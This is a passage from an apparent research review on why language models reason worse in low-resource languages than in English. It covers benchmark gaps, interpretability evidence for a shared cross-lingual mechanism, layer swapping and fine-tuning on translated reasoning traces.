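Kang and Kim instead used reinforcement learning to teach the model to call a translator itself. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the model didn't call the translator, 1.1 if it called the translator on a question where translation helps a lot, and 0.9 if the call was unnecessary. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 8.4 points higher on average than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It called the translator mainly for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in the training data. The comparison slightly favors the method, because only the model trained this way had help from GPT-4.1. Still, an outside translator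 can evidently make up for much of what a small model lacks in Swahili, as the common-core view predicts, provided users accept reasoning in English.

### Does reasoning in English cause the errors?

In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) instead attribute such misreadings to reasoning in English, and suggest that reasoning in the question's language might avoid them. They collected wrong answers that QwQ-32B, an open Qwen reasoning model, gave after reasoning in English. GPT-4o mini then judged which ones came from a translation mistake that QwQ-32B would not have made if it had reasoned in the question's language.

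On MGSM, these "lost in translation" errors made up 30 percent of wrong answers in high-resource languages and 77 percent in low-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, they made up 33 to 44 percent.

It is difficult to judge what a model would have done in another language. A model that turns the Korean for "hour" into "minute" may not know the Korean word well enough, in which case it would make the same mistake when reasoning in Korean. Saji and colleagues' accuracy figures also suggest that native reasoning would not solve the problem. Reasoning in English was generally more accurate, and its advantage grew as languages became lower-resource, which is also where they found the most translation errors. If native reasoning avoids those errors, it must introduce even more of its own. A better test would take the questions a model mistranslates and count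 how many it solves when reasoning in the original language.

### Larger models still struggle with native reasoning

Barua and colleagues tested how much model size helps by giving the 60 AIME problems, in English and nine other languages, to DeepSeek's distilled models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained all four on the same 800,000 reasoning traces, which makes them convenient to compare. But they don't differ only in size, because DeepSeek built the two smallest on the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5.

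When the models reasoned in English, they did as well on Chinese and French questions as on English ones at every size. The larger models came within about 10 percent of their English accuracy in Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian. Accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili remained much lower even at 32 billion parameters, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' view that comprehension is a serious obstacle in low-resource languages.

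Native reasoning improved much less. In all nine languages, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English, and its native reasoning gap averaged 28.8 points. Two larger models built on Meta's Llama 3.3 had the same problem.

| Model | All English (%) | English-pivoted average (%) | Native average (%) | Loss from comprehension (points) | Native reasoning gap (points) |
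|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.3 | 52.6 | 24.2 | 3.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 69.7 | 65.5 | 24.7 | 4.2 | 40.8 |

In Swahili, the 70-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point of accuracy to understanding the question, then 30 more when it had to reason in Swahili. Part of its average gap across languages comes from counting traces in the wrong language as failures. When told to reason in Japanese, the model often used Chinese instead, and only 25 percent of its traces met the language requirement. Without Japanese, the average gap is still about 26 points.

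The token limit also lowers accuracy. Barua and colleagues stopped every answer at 32,768 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model's native answers averaged 31,100 tokens in Telugu and 28,300 in Marathi. Most of the Telugu answers must have reached the limit. But the averages were only 15,700 tokens in Chinese and 7,700 in French, so the limit can't be the main reason for the poor results in those languages.

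### Why long problems are worse

The native reasoning gap was much smaller on the academic questions in MMLU-ProX, which needed about a quarter as many tokens when the model reasoned in English. In high- and mid-resource languages, native reasoning did about as well as English-pivoted reasoning, and at 32 billion parameters it did better in Chinese and French. Barua and colleagues think the length of the argument explains the difference.

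A small weakness in one language at each reasoning step could matter far more in a long argument than in a short one. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time in English and 99 percent of the time in Thai, and never corrects a mistake. It would complete a 20-step argument without error 90 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Thai. For 200 steps, the figures would be 37 and 13 percent. Real models do correct themselves, but the gap between languages could still grow with length.

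Easy problems may also depend less on the written trace. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes experiments that cut traces short to see whether the model could already give the answer. It often could on MGSM, even before the trace had stated the answer, but rarely on AIME. One measure of this hidden computation fell from 0.38 on MGSM to 0.03 on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model working in English. If a model can solve a school problem largely without its trace, making it write the trace in Thai does little harm. The comparison between MMLU-ProX and AIME doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, since the MMLU-ProX questions are multiple-choice and depend more on knowledge.

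### What goes wrong in a native trace

Barua and colleagues compared errors in 100 wrong answers per language and setting from the 70-billion-parameter model, all written in the required language. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the most important error in each answer. Native speakers checked 20 of its choices in each of four languages and mostly agreed.

Writing failures, such as repeating a phrase endlessly or leaving out the final answer, rose from 0.7 percent of errors with English-pivoted reasoning to 11.3 percent with native reasoning, while faulty reasoning steps fell from 47.6 to 34.4 percent of errors. But the model also got more problems wrong with native reasoning, 76 percent compared with 47 percent. Multiplying the shares by these error rates shows that writing failures rose from roughly 0.3 to 9 percent of all problems, and faulty reasoning steps rose from roughly 22 to 26 percent.

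| Main error | English-pivoted, per 100 attempts | Native, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning step | 23 | 26 |
| Missing or misused concept | 10 | 19 |
| Writing failure | 0.3 | 9 |
| Misread question or miscalculation | 14 | 22 |

The counts are approximate, partly because the sample excluded traces in the wrong language. They suggest that faulty reasoning steps became slightly more common, and that writing failures explain less than a third of the extra errors behind the native reasoning gap on these problems. Conceptual errors, such as using the wrong formula, contributed about as much as writing failures. In Telugu, their share of errors doubled from 14 to 28 percent. Perhaps the model had learned some theorems in English and couldn't recall them while writing Telugu, much as smaller models failed to recall facts across languages in the StrategyQA experiments.

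Native traces may also contain less checking. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to count how often QwQ-32B verified a step, set a subgoal, abandoned a failed approach or worked backward from the goal. QwQ-32B did all of these more often when it reasoned in English, but GPT-4o mini may be worse at spotting such behaviour in Telugu than in English.

### Two different gaps

The method Kang and colleagues use could not have detected any of this, because their models reasoned in English whatever the language of the question. When the question is in Swahili, their "reasoning" stage still measures reasoning in English, and their "writing" stage covers only the final response. A model that could not reason in Swahili at all could get the same scores. Kang and colleagues divide up the comprehension loss, A(en, en) − A(x, en), while the largest loss Barua and colleagues found is the native reasoning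 gap, A(x, en) − A(x, x).

Kang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that models seldom reason in other languages by default, and that when they do, the language is usually a high-resource one. That is reasonable for explaining how current models behave, but it doesn't cover the case of a Swahili speaker who wants to follow the steps.

The results also depend on which models are tested. Qwen3-4B misread most Swahili arithmetic problems, while the 70-billion-parameter model understood competition problems in Swahili almost as well as in English. As models grow, misunderstanding the question should account for less of the lost accuracy, and reasoning in the question's language for more.

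### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much the final answer depends on the trace versus the question. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve the MGSM problems by native reasoning in eleven languages. They then gave the model each question with the trace it had written for the same problem in another language, and asked for the final answer straight away.

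The model answered 87 percent of the Telugu questions correctly with Chinese traces, but only 40 percent of the Chinese questions with Telugu traces. Accuracy mostly followed the trace, so the loss happens before the model writes its final answer. This supports Kang and colleagues' estimate that little accuracy is lost in writing the answer, and extends it to native reasoning. The result doesn't show whether a Telugu trace is bad because the model misread the question or because it reasoned badly, since either would spoil the trace.

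The model also seemed to make poor use of traces in low-resource languages. When Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to translate Swahili and Telugu traces into English, accuracy usually rose, even though the arguments were the same. In another experiment, they changed a number in the last sentence of a trace. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered with the false number 12 percent of the time in English, 46 percent in French and 60 percent in Swahili. If models are generally worse at catching mistakes in their Swahili traces, long arguments in Swahili will lose the most accuracy. But two Qwen3 models seldom repeated the false number in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the test problems during training.

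### Changing only the language of the question

Lasbordes and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each reason in one language, whatever the language of the question. This let them separate misreading a question from reasoning poorly in its language. Across five tests, the Swahili copy averaged 72.4 percent on English questions and 67.0 percent on Swahili ones, although it wrote its reasoning in Swahili both times and its fine-tuning included no English. The French, German and Spanish copies also did better on English questions, by 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the Chinese copy did better by 3.7 points.

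Lasbordes and colleagues conclude that understanding the question remains a primary bottleneck even for models trained to reason natively. Their English copy, which averaged 77.0 percent on English questions, also lets us estimate the effect of the trace language. Using Swahili instead of English lowered accuracy by an estimated 4.6 points for the trace and 5.5 for the question. For French, the estimated losses were 3.2 points for the trace and 1.4 for the question. The Swahili average combines very different results from individual tests.

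| Test | English question, English trace (%) | English question, Swahili trace (%) | Swahili question, Swahili trace (%) | Cost of the trace (points) | Cost of the question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 62.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 55.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| General knowledge | 81.7 | 79.0 | 62.0 | 2.7 | 17.0 |
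| Programming | 85.8 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The results of Barua and colleagues suggest that on competition mathematics, reasoning in Swahili lowered accuracy almost three times as much as reading the question in Swahili. On general knowledge, reading the question in Swahili lowered accuracy six times as much as reasoning in it, and this one test accounts for over 60 percent of the average loss from reading the question. Some of the 17 points lost this way on general knowledge may come from failed recall instead of misreading.

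More Swahili text in pretraining could plausibly reduce the loss on general knowledge, whatever its cause. The 11-point loss on competition mathematics looks harder to reduce this way, because it remained after the model had trained on about 400,000 Swahili examples, many with long reasoning traces. Those examples were machine translations, though, so some of the loss may come from poor training text.

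## Whether the network has one reasoning mechanism for all languages

The loss of accuracy in Swahili on competition mathematics has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have built a separate, weaker mechanism for reasoning in Swahili, or the network may have one mechanism for every language and connect Swahili text to it poorly. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers examine the network's internal computations while it runs, or replace parts of one network with parts of another.

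### Layers that read, layers that work on meaning, layers that write

According to Sawant and Krejčí's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a language model has a list of numbers for each token, called its state, and every layer reads this state and adds to it. Attention heads in each layer move information between tokens, and the rest of the layer processes the information at each token. After the last layer, the network scores every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

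Many researchers think the early layers assemble words from fragments and detect the language, the middle layers work on meaning in a form common to all languages, and the late layers choose words in the output language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) provided influential early evidence from Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with *fleur*, leaving the model to supply the Chinese character for "flower".

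To follow the answer as it formed, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to the state after an earlier layer:

P(word t at layer j) = exp(Uₜ · hⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(Uₛ · hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the state after layer j, Uₜ is the list of numbers the network uses to score word t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese character nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese character overtook it only near the end.

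Wendler and colleagues found that the states in Llama 2's middle layers lay partly outside the directions that pick out words in any language. They proposed that these layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker conclusion than that the model translates into English, reasons in English, and translates back.

The logit lens can't prove which language a layer works in, because it has to express even a language-neutral concept as a word, probably an English one if the model was trained mostly on English. It also assumes that middle layers encode words the same way as the last layer. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, but the correction learns to predict the final output. When that output is Chinese, the correction would turn an English intermediate state into Chinese, hiding the English that Wendler and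 colleagues were looking for.

More generally, finding information in a layer doesn't show how the network uses it, as Sawant and Krejčí point out about similar methods. To learn that, an experimenter has to change the layer's state and see whether the output changes.

### English nouns in other languages' sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used both approaches on models writing whole sentences. They counted a word as routed through English if the logit lens showed its English equivalent in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, it routed the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" through English, but not *du* and *le*. The amount of routing varied widely between models, including for Mandarin.

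| Model | Languages in pretraining, as listed by Schut and colleagues | Mandarin words routed through English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 1 | 71 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8 | 55 |
| Aya 23, 35 billion | 23 | 41 |

The models with broader pretraining rely less on English, but this is weak evidence because there are only four models and they differ in many other ways. Schut and colleagues suggest that larger models may also rely less on English. Size wouldn't explain why Aya relies on English less than Llama does, since Llama has twice as many parameters.

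Schut and colleagues then changed the models' states with steering vectors. For example, subtracting a model's state for "hate" from its state for "love" gives a vector that pushes the text towards love when added to the model's state. Even when a model was writing in another language, vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in that language. They conclude that the models make key decisions in an English-centred space.

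Alternatively, the space may be common to all languages, with topics simply more distinct in the models' English states. Either way, English and French probably share something, because an English vector can steer a French sentence. Schut and colleagues also blended the English and Dutch states for "the capital of Canada". Blending hardly affected accuracy on such questions and mainly changed the language of the answer.

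### Tracing one answer through Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers replaced part of the network with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute. It has 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as smallness or a French quotation mark.

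The circuits for the three sentences had the same three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the concept it applies to (small) and the language. Lindsey and colleagues changed each part separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English sentence, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language it was writing. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the logit lens provides, because the same change had the same effect in all three languages.

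The swaps raised the synonym features to six times their normal strength, although the switch happened at around four times normal in every language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

However, the shared features for "large" led more directly to English words than to words in other languages, which relied more on extra features that specified the output language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual system, and Wendler and colleagues hold a similar view.

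The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It takes the movement of information between tokens as given, without explaining it. The step from "small" to "large" depends on that movement, so the researchers could see little of the most interesting part of the computation. Finding an opposite also requires very little reasoning.

### Does the sharing come from English?

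All of these models were trained mostly on English or on data that their developers don't fully disclose. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, pretrained their own small models to test whether the dominance of English causes the sharing. Their main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20 to 90 percent of the training text, depending on the model, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. They also trained a model without any English.

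They scored each transcoder feature by how evenly it responded to the five languages:

score = −Σ pₗ ln pₗ ÷ ln 5

where pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

At every proportion of English, scores were low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared middle layers don't require English or any other dominant language. However, raising the proportion of English increased the overlap between other languages' features and English ones from 77 to 84 percent.

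These results help reconcile the earlier ones. A network trained on several languages seems to develop common representations whether or not English dominates its training data, and a large amount of English pulls them towards English. This supports the first premise of the transfer view, that networks merge languages to save capacity. It doesn't show that adding languages makes the shared part better at reasoning. The researchers traced simple sentences, such as one that names the four seasons and that the model must complete with the word "seasons", and models this small could not have solved the competition problems.

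Harrasse and colleagues also looked at why performance still differs between languages. Although they had trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, it often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers then recombined. When they fine-tuned a model on Arabic, German or Chinese, the features changed most in the late layers. Much of the difference in these models therefore seems to arise in reading and writing a language, as the common-core view predicts.

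### From shared concepts to shared reasoning

A model could represent "flower" the same way in several languages and still carry out deductions differently in each. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a shared reasoning mechanism by writing out 18 kinds of reasoning, such as syllogisms and greatest common divisors, in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They gave these to five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

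A simple classifier trained on the models' states for text in one form could often identify the kind of reasoning in text of another form. In the four larger models, it was right 53 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. But the states correlated much more strongly with the form of the text (0.43 to 0.53) than with the kind of reasoning (0.10 to 0.20).

Yuan and Su also found ten directions in the middle layers that mostly encode the kind of reasoning. When they replaced only these with values from another form, the models' most likely next token stayed the same in 90 to 96 percent of cases. But the states have between 1,600 and 4,096 dimensions, so changing any ten directions might have little effect. Every text also included its conclusion, so the models had nothing left to solve.

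*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* comes closer to reasoning itself. As well as cutting traces short, it examines the states of three DeepSeek models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as they work on mathematics in eleven languages. Its measure of hidden reasoning is

score = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here a(r) is the model's accuracy after it has seen a fraction r of its trace, and g(r) is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part. If accuracy is 60 percent at some point and half of the correct answers already appear in the visible part, that point contributes 0.3 to the score. On school mathematics, the largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. The smallest scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili.

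Memorised answers explain only part of this. The researchers took problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without a reasoning trace, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32 percent of the changed problems. When they reworded the original problems but kept the numbers the same, it got 81 percent right.

The logit lens showed that the correct answer became more prominent from layer to layer in much the same way in all eleven languages, although the models did much better in some languages than in others. The researchers take this similarity as a sign of a common mechanism. However, the answer was always a number, written identically in every language, so the lens could not show what language the earlier steps were in. The curves tracking the answer across layers were also alike on AIME, where the models rarely reached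 the answer early. This suggests that the curves may reflect how the layers handle numbers more than they reflect successful reasoning.

Comparing the states themselves is more informative. The states for Chinese and Russian problems were close to those for the English versions despite the different scripts, while the states for Telugu and Japanese were further away. In German, the states stayed close to English even when the model got the problem wrong, so a shared right answer can't explain the similarity. In Thai, they were closer to English when the model was right, and in Swahili they were less similar whether it was right or wrong. Languages with little training text may therefore connect less well to a shared mechanism, or rely partly on mechanisms of their own.

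### Attention heads that link two facts

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the parts of a network that do a specific piece of reasoning. They used questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" The model must first work out the country, Canada, which they call the bridge, and then find its capital. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. In each language, they kept only questions whose two halves the model could answer separately.

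When it had the necessary facts, Llama did about equally well in all five languages. The reported counts imply that it correctly answered 35 percent of these questions in both English and Korean, and 30 to 33 percent in the other three languages. Qwen's results were less even, at 41 percent in English and 25 to 33 percent elsewhere. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the questions that passed the filter differed between languages, but they fit the finding that models have more trouble recalling facts across languages than reasoning from them.

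Each model has 5,120 attention heads. To find those that carry the bridge to the answer, Kim and colleagues scored every head:

score = z(first half) + z(whole question) − z(second half)

Each z measures how much the head matters for that kind of question, relative to other heads. Kim and colleagues subtract the z for the second half because the second half names Canada, so the model doesn't have to work out the bridge. Heads that scored highly in all five languages became candidates for a general set. They then removed these candidates and took the highest-scoring remaining heads for each language except English. After further checks, Llama had 70 general heads and Qwen had 42.

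They then doubled the output of the general heads on questions a model had answered correctly in English but not in the other language.

| Language | Llama: language-specific heads | Llama: failures rescued (%) | Qwen: language-specific heads | Qwen: failures rescued (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 8 | 41.0 | 87 | 23.0 |
| Chinese | 11 | 51.5 | 38 | 31.7 |
| Japanese | 31 | 51.7 | 28 | 12.0 |
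| Spanish | 9 | 36.9 | 31 | 34.8 |

Doubling the same number of random heads from the same layers corrected about 10 percent of the wrong answers in Llama and 5 percent in Qwen. Doubling the selected heads also made 10 to 13 percent of the correct answers wrong. On a set split evenly between questions originally answered right and wrong, it raised accuracy from 50 percent to 67 percent in Llama and 58 percent in Qwen.

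For many of the questions it got wrong, the model evidently had the facts and the means to connect them. This is hard to reconcile with a strict foundation view, which holds that the model must learn this kind of reasoning separately in each language. It isn't clear why the model got these questions wrong, though. The general heads' output was about as strong when the model failed as when it succeeded, so doubling that output may have compensated for a fault elsewhere.

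Kim and colleagues also conclude that each language has its own, almost entirely separate circuit, but their selection procedure produces some of this separation. The general and language-specific sets of heads can't overlap, because they removed the candidates for the general set before choosing the language-specific ones. Removing the heads common to all five languages also removes much of the overlap any two of them would have had. A head that just makes the cut-off in Korean and just misses it in Chinese also counts as purely Korean.

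They measure the remaining overlap between two languages with the Jaccard index:

J = heads in both sets ÷ heads in either set

The average index was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen, but even a small index can reflect far more overlap than chance would predict. Qwen's Korean and Chinese sets have 87 and 38 heads, and their index of 0.097 means that they share 11. Two sets of the same sizes, drawn at random from the heads that remained after the procedure removed the most widely shared ones, would be expected to share fewer than one.

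The language-specific heads do have an effect. When Kim and colleagues replaced the output of Llama's general heads with an average value, the probability of the right answer to a Korean question typically fell by a factor of about 8. Doing the same to its eight Korean heads reduced it by only 11 percent. In Qwen, the probability of the right answer to a Chinese question fell by a factor of 2.8 when the general heads were disabled and 2.5 when the Chinese heads were. Llama seems to depend mainly on a mechanism shared across languages, and Qwen on a mixture of shared and language-specific mechanisms.

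The evidence that Llama has separate sets of heads for different languages is fragile. A head counted as language-specific only if the state of its layer could make the model name the bridge in at least one of several trials. Requiring three trials left Llama with one Korean head, 13 Japanese heads and none for Chinese or Spanish. None of the five languages is low-resource, and the models answered without writing out any steps, so the same heads may matter less when a model writes a long chain of reasoning in Swahili.

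### Moving the English middle layers into other models

Lasbordes and colleagues tested long reasoning traces directly with their method, Layer Swap. For each layer of their six Qwen3-8B copies, one per language, they calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters in the same direction in each pair:

cosine = (Δₐ · Δᵦ) ÷ (|Δₐ| × |Δᵦ|)

where Δₐ and Δᵦ are the changes to that layer in two copies. Identical directions give 1, and unrelated changes to so many parameters would give almost exactly 0. The average over all pairs was low at both ends of the stack and about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22.

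In these layers, 65 to 74 percent of the variation in the six changes lies along one direction. This adds little to the evidence from the pairwise cosines, because six equally large changes with pairwise cosines of 0.6 would automatically give 67 percent, or (1 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ 6. The training sets were also translations of the same English examples, so some of the agreement may come from training on the same problems, formulas and code, not from a general tendency to reason in the same place.

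Swapping layers is a stronger test. Lasbordes and colleagues moved blocks of ten layers from the English copy of the model into the French one, at different positions. Moving only early layers kept the reasoning trace in French but barely improved accuracy. When the block extended beyond layer 22, the model no longer reasoned reliably in French. Moving layers 13 to 22 improved accuracy and left almost every trace in French. These results fit the idea that late layers control the language of the output.

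Swapping the same ten layers worked for German, Spanish and Swahili. In Chinese, it made about 60 percent of the traces switch to English partway through, so the researchers swapped only layers 13 to 20. The table shows how much of the native reasoning gap the swap closed, first on the average of five tests and then on competition mathematics alone. The last column is calculated from their published scores.

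| Language | Gain on five tests (points) | Share of gap closed, five tests (%) | Share of gap closed, AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.4 | 89 | 48 |
| German | 2.6 | 83 | 50 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | over 100 | 46 |
| Swahili | 2.1 | 60 | 22 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 27 | 25 |

The averages look better than the AIME results partly because they include school mathematics, where the swapped models beat even the English-pivoted ones in every language except Chinese. In French, for example, the swapped models solved 97.4 percent of the problems and the English-pivoted ones solved 94.5 percent. On AIME, which needs the longest arguments, at least half of the gap remained in every language. Long reasoning in the native language therefore also depends on something outside the English layers, or on how well the other layers work with them.

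The French result also held in another model, SmolLM3-3B, where the swap closed about three quarters of a 1.9-point gap, though again much less of the gap on AIME. The English layers did not seem to harm local knowledge. The swapped models did about as well as the originals, or better, on everyday questions written by native speakers, many about local customs.

The donor's language shouldn't matter if the middle layers were neutral, but only the English ones helped the French model.

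| Source of the French model's middle layers | Average on five French tests (%) |
|---|---|
| French (no swap) | 72.4 |
| English | 74.7 |
| Chinese | 72.3 |
| German | 72.1 |

This fits their view that pretraining had already centred the common mechanism on English, as the steering experiments also suggested.

The same control provides some evidence that the languages share a reasoning mechanism. The French model reasoned almost exactly as well with ten layers trained on Chinese traces as with its own, which would be surprising if those layers contained a separate Chinese way of reasoning. But all the copies started from the same base model, and fine-tuning may have changed the middle layers only slightly, which could partly explain the result. Transplanting the base model's layers instead would show how much the fine-tuning of those layers matters.

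The English donor's advantage may also come more from the quality of its training data than from English itself. The English copy was trained on original traces, while all the others were trained on machine translations made in chunks of about 2,000 tokens, which left the full traces somewhat less coherent. The German and Chinese copies were no better at reasoning than the French one, so there was little reason to expect their layers to improve it. To separate the two explanations, someone could translate the French traces back into English, train a donor on them, and see whether its layers still help.

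## How far fine-tuning on reasoning traces closes the gap

Lasbordes and colleagues swapped layers between copies of Qwen3-8B that had each been trained on about 10 billion tokens, most of them in reasoning traces. Few developers can collect that much in French, let alone Swahili, so it matters how far smaller amounts go. The amount needed also helps show what pretraining contributed. A thousand examples can't teach a model Telugu, so if that many can get it to reason in Telugu, it must already have had most of what it needed.

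### English traces only

The simplest approach is to fine-tune on English traces and hope that the reasoning skill carries over to other languages. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Yong and colleagues gave models trained this way more computation for reasoning. According to Barua and colleagues, the extra computation improved mathematical accuracy in high-resource languages but not in low-resource ones. The models reasoned mainly in English, and longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the question.

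Training on more English traces seems to reach the same limit. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 English traces, and Lasbordes and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 480,000 English examples. Both tested their fine-tuned models on the 60 AIME problems, with the models reasoning in English.

| Language of the question | After 20,000 English traces (%) | After 480,000 English examples (%) |
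|---|---|---|
| English | 42.3 | 62.9 |
| French | 45.7 | 61.4 |
| Swahili | 24.7 | 24.8 |

The two groups used different translations and settings, so the nearly identical Swahili scores are partly a coincidence. Still, the extra training helped about as much with French questions as with English ones, but apparently didn't help with Swahili ones.

English traces can also improve native reasoning. When it had to reason in French, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 32.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems after training on 1,000 English traces and 89.2 percent after training on 20,000. Accuracy rose much less in English, from 92.6 to 94.6 percent, and in native Swahili reasoning, from 13.0 to 21.2 percent. Some of the French gain comes from the model staying in French more often, since the share of its AIME traces in French rose from 71 to 98 percent. The 1,000 and 20,000 traces also came from different collections,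 so the two training runs differ in more than the number of traces.

Neither set contained any French traces, so the extra English data in the larger set could only help French reasoning through cross-lingual transfer. But Barua and colleagues attribute the larger set's success to its size "rather than effective cross-lingual transfer".

### A hundred traces in the user's language

To test how little native data is enough, Qi and colleagues trained six copies of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, each on 100 or 250 mathematics examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Before this training, averaged over eleven languages, the model wrote its reasoning traces in the requested language on 48.5 percent of AIME problems and solved 17.4 percent. Starting each trace with a sentence in the user's language raised the share written in that language to 90.7 percent but cut accuracy to 8.3 percent.

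Training on as few as 100 examples had a similar effect. The model thought in the requested language more often, but accuracy still suffered. That small a set evidently taught it which language to use without making it good at reasoning in that language.

The starting model made this a hard test. DeepSeek built it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose mathematics training had already damaged native reasoning. Telugu wasn't among the languages that Barua and colleagues list for Qwen2.5. DeepSeek had also trained the model on 800,000 reasoning traces, so fine-tuning on a hundred examples was unlikely to outweigh that training.

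### A thousand traces

Barua and colleagues instead started from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They took s1K, a set of 1,000 English traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and made two versions of it in each of nine languages. For the translated version, Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the English traces. For the distilled version, they made DeepSeek-R1 reason in the target language, sampling again until all 1,000 traces passed a language check. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each of the 18 sets.

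The table gives accuracy with native reasoning for some of the languages and tests.

| Test and language | 1,000 English traces (%) | 20,000 English traces (%) | 1,000 distilled traces (%) | 1,000 translated traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, French | 13.3 | 31.0 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| AIME, Telugu | 4.0 | 3.3 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| MMLU-ProX, French | 31.0 | 66.2 | 48.0 | 59.5 |
| MMLU-ProX, Telugu | 12.8 | 15.5 | 35.9 | 34.0 |
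| MMLU-ProX, Swahili | 8.2 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 26.5 |

In French, fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces worked slightly better on AIME than fine-tuning on 1,000 translated ones, and clearly better on the academic questions of MMLU-ProX. In Telugu and Swahili, the 1,000 translated traces worked much better. With equal numbers of traces, those in the target language worked better in all three languages. On MATH-500, the average score over the nine languages was 33.4 percent after fine-tuning on 1,000 English traces and 78.3 percent after fine-tuning on 1,000 translated ones.

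Native-language traces raise accuracy partly by keeping the model in the right language, since a trace in the wrong language counts as a wrong answer. After training on 1,000 English traces, the model kept to French in 71 percent of its AIME attempts and scored about 19 percent, against 29 percent after training on French traces. In Telugu, the share of attempts in the right language rose only from 90 to 100 percent, while accuracy nearly quadrupled, so the native traces must also have improved the model's reasoning, or at least its reading of the questions.

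The Swahili result is still poor. Guessing would score about 10 percent on MMLU-ProX, and the same base model scores about 70 percent in English after either kind of English training.

Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team's finished reasoning model, did even worse in Swahili. It solved 97.8 percent of MATH-500 problems in English and 8.4 percent in Swahili, less than half of what the base model solved after training on 20,000 English traces. It kept to Swahili on nearly all its AIME attempts, so switching languages probably doesn't explain the low score. Large-scale post-training seems able to weaken a model's native-language reasoning, or at least leave it undeveloped. The copies trained on a thousand native-language traces beat Qwen3-8B in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili.

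### Why translated traces did better

Averaged over the three tests, models fine-tuned on translated traces scored 24.2 points higher in Chinese and 9.2 points higher in French than models fine-tuned on distilled traces. In most other languages the advantage was 1 to 4 points, and in Marathi the models fine-tuned on distilled traces did better. Barua and colleagues did not test what caused these differences.

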